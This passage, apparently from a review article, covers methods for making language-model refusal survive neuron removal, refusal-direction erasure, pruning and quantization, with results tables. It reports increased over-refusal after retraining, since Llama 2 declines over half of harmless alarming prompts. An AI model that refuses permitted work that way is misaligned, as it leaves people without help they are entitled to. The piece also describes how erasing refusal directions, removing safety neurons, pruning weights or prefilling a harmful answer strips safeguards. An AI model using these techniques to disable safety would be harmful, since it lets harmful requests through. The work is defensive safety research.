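Two related methods change which neurons are silent during training. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) updates the list of safety neurons as training proceeds, because a list made at the start can go out of date. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 8,000 highest-ranked refusal neurons silent throughout training and silences a random 15 percent of the other neurons' activations at each step. The random silencing should stop refusal from concentrating in a new small set of neurons.

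Xie and colleagues found that refusal can withstand the loss of many neurons and still depend on one direction. After they removed the most important refusal neurons from both versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the original model fulfilled 279 of 313 harmful requests and the retrained one only 9. But when they erased a single direction instead, the retrained model fulfilled 289, nearly as many as the original's 299. Its refusal seems to have been spread across many neurons whose outputs still added up along one direction. When they erased a single direction in Llama 3.2 3B, the retrained model fulfilled only 17 requests, compared with 133 for the original.

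Much of the resistance to neuron removal came from additional training. After neuron removal, versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained with ordinary fine-tuning or only parts of the method fulfilled between 21 and 38 requests, already far below 279.

Xie and colleagues also pruned weights using Wanda scores. After pruning, the original Qwen model fulfilled 87 harmful requests and the retrained one fulfilled 4. The original Llama model fulfilled 303 and the retrained one fulfilled 9. This is the closest any of these redundancy studies came to ordinary pruning. However, Xie and colleagues treated the pruning as an attack and didn't report the sparsity or calibration text, so we can't infer from the result how the models would respond to normal compression.

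### Several refusal directions

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tried to create separate refusal mechanisms directly. A fail-closed valve shuts when it loses power. Similarly, a fail-closed model would keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism stops working.

Their training has ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to a list. They then erase every direction on the list from the model's activations on harmful prompts and train it to refuse anyway. If h is a set of activations, the model continues with

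h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the whole list. The training objective is

L = −Σ ln p(refusal tokens, with the listed directions erased) + λ × D(original, retrained),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on harmless prompts, and λ is 1. The first term teaches a new way to refuse, and the second discourages changes to ordinary answers. The researchers used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, with answers written by the original model in almost every case.

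The table shows harmful compliance averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, and again after the researchers found and erased a refusal direction in each finished model. The second figure averages two ways of finding that direction. Over-refusal is the share of 50 harmless but alarming prompts that the model declined:

| Model | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: retrained | Direction erased: original | Direction erased: retrained | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: retrained |
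|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 0.8% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 92.5% | 8.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 92.0% | 0.8% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | – | – | 6% | 4% |

Average accuracy on six general tests fell by less than 1 point in every model. Over-refusal was a bigger problem. After retraining, Llama 2 declined more than half of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and Gemma 2 9B declined about a quarter. All five models still answered at least 96 percent of ordinary requests. Each training step took about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

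When the researchers erased all ten directions from the retrained Llama 3 8B, its compliance with harmful requests rose only from 0 to 1 percent. In a version whose training had erased only the newest direction in each round, compliance rose to 97 percent. A model can therefore learn several refusal directions that are not independent of one another.

The 1 percent figure probably overstates the redundancy, because training had prepared the model for almost exactly that test. A new search of the finished model found a direction whose removal raised harmful compliance to 17 percent, still far below the original model's 93 percent. The ten directions also weren't equally useful. Only three, when strengthened individually, made the model refuse more than 90 percent of harmless requests, and the last five were barely active on harmful prompts.

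Coalson and Hong also removed safety-critical weights, choosing them much as Wei and colleagues did. Three of the four original models reached at least 85 percent compliance with harmful requests while losing less than 8 percent in general accuracy. The retrained models lost about 19 percent before compliance first passed that level. The researchers see this as evidence of redundancy, but it could also mean that refusal overlaps more with other abilities after retraining, because disabling it did more damage to them.

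Having several refusal directions didn't always help once a harmful answer had begun. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the retrained Llama 3 8B still gave a harmful response at least 83.5 percent of the time. Across all five models, retraining lowered the average rate from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. A compression error that changed the first words of an answer might therefore still be dangerous in some of these models, though the researchers didn't compress any of them.

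### Training for tolerance to small changes

The third method aims to make refusal less sensitive to small changes in the weights, wherever refusal is located. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use zeroth-order optimization, which measures a model's error at slightly altered weights instead of calculating the exact slope. If θ is the list of weights, f is the error on safety examples, v is a random direction and β is a small distance, the estimated slope is

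g = (f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv))/(2β) × v.

The software moves the weights against g, towards the side with the lower error. Averaged over many random directions, this lowers the error across a neighbourhood of weight settings, not just at one point. The quantity the researchers want to reduce is the average rise in error when random noise of size ρ disturbs the weights. For small ρ, this is approximately

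(ρ²/2) × Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ measures how sharply the error curves as weight i changes. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the damage, and a flatter region of settings reduces it. Since removing one bit roughly doubles the size of rounding errors, the same reasoning suggests why each lost bit can matter more than the one before.

Liu, Wu and colleagues began with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then added ten zeroth-order steps, either across the whole model or only in the layers where noise and quantization did the most damage to safety. The table shows harmful compliance for Llama 3 8B Instruct according to one AI judge:

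| Version | Uncompressed | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Zeroth-order steps, all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Zeroth-order steps, selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement, lowering compliance in the 4-bit-weight model by 12 points, while the zeroth-order steps lowered it by 2.3 points at most. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have used 300 requests, so 2.3 points is about seven answers. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, that difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. But the zeroth-order steps also lowered compliance according to two other judges, and they did better on average than ten more steps of ordinary training.

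The choice of layers also affected the results. When the researchers chose layers by their Wanda scores, compliance in the 4-bit-weight model rose to 13.7 percent after the zeroth-order steps. Evidently, a layer can rank high for pruning without being a good place to improve resistance to rounding.

Compression left little damage to repair in Qwen2 7B. Rounding the original model's weights to 4 bits slightly lowered harmful compliance, from 29.7 to 27.7 percent. After ordinary safety training, the 4-bit model's rate was 8.7 percent, and the zeroth-order steps reduced it to 7.7 percent.

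The ordinary stage lowered Llama's average score on 11 general tests from 67.8 to 66.5 percent and raised its perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4. The zeroth-order steps hardly changed either figure and took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 for the ordinary stage. Liu, Wu and colleagues didn't test over-refusal or pruning.

Other work also aims for flatter settings. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) trains against the most damaging small change to the safety-critical weights instead of a random one. *SAFE* (2025) found that seeking flat settings improved the general performance of pruned image and language models, which is some reason to try it on refusal.

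### Which kinds of spread should resist compression?

The methods create different kinds of spread, and researchers have tested them on different kinds of damage:

| Method | What it appears to create | Deliberate damage tested | Ordinary compression tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | Redundancy, probably with a wider margin | Removal of neurons and a direction | None |
| Xie and colleagues | Many contributions, still feeding one direction in Qwen2.5 7B | Removal of neurons, weights and a direction | None |
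| Coalson and Hong | Redundancy, with signs of overlap | Removal of weights and directions | None |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Lower sensitivity to small changes, with no direct evidence of spread | Random noise in weights and activations | 4-bit quantization |

As in the threshold example, refusal that depends on many small contributions should withstand rounding if the errors are random and the margin is wide. It should also hold up better if it is less sensitive to small changes.

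Refusal should be best protected against pruning when it depends on weights with high importance scores, which pruning tends to keep. Retraining that moved refusal into those weights could greatly raise the sparsity at which refusal fails, even without adding a second refusal mechanism.

Separate refusal directions offer less certain protection. Two perpendicular directions can still depend on the same weights, since one matrix can contribute to both, so pruning that matrix could weaken both. Redundancy would protect refusal from skipped layers only if the mechanisms were in different layers, and Coalson and Hong separated them only by direction.

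These methods also add safety training, so if a model trained this way refuses more often after compression, the reason might be a wider margin rather than the spread of refusal. To isolate the effect of spread, researchers could train two copies on the same examples, switching off the safety neurons in only one, and then prune or quantize both identically. If the copies refused equally often before compression, any difference afterwards would show whether spreading refusal protects it from ordinary compression.
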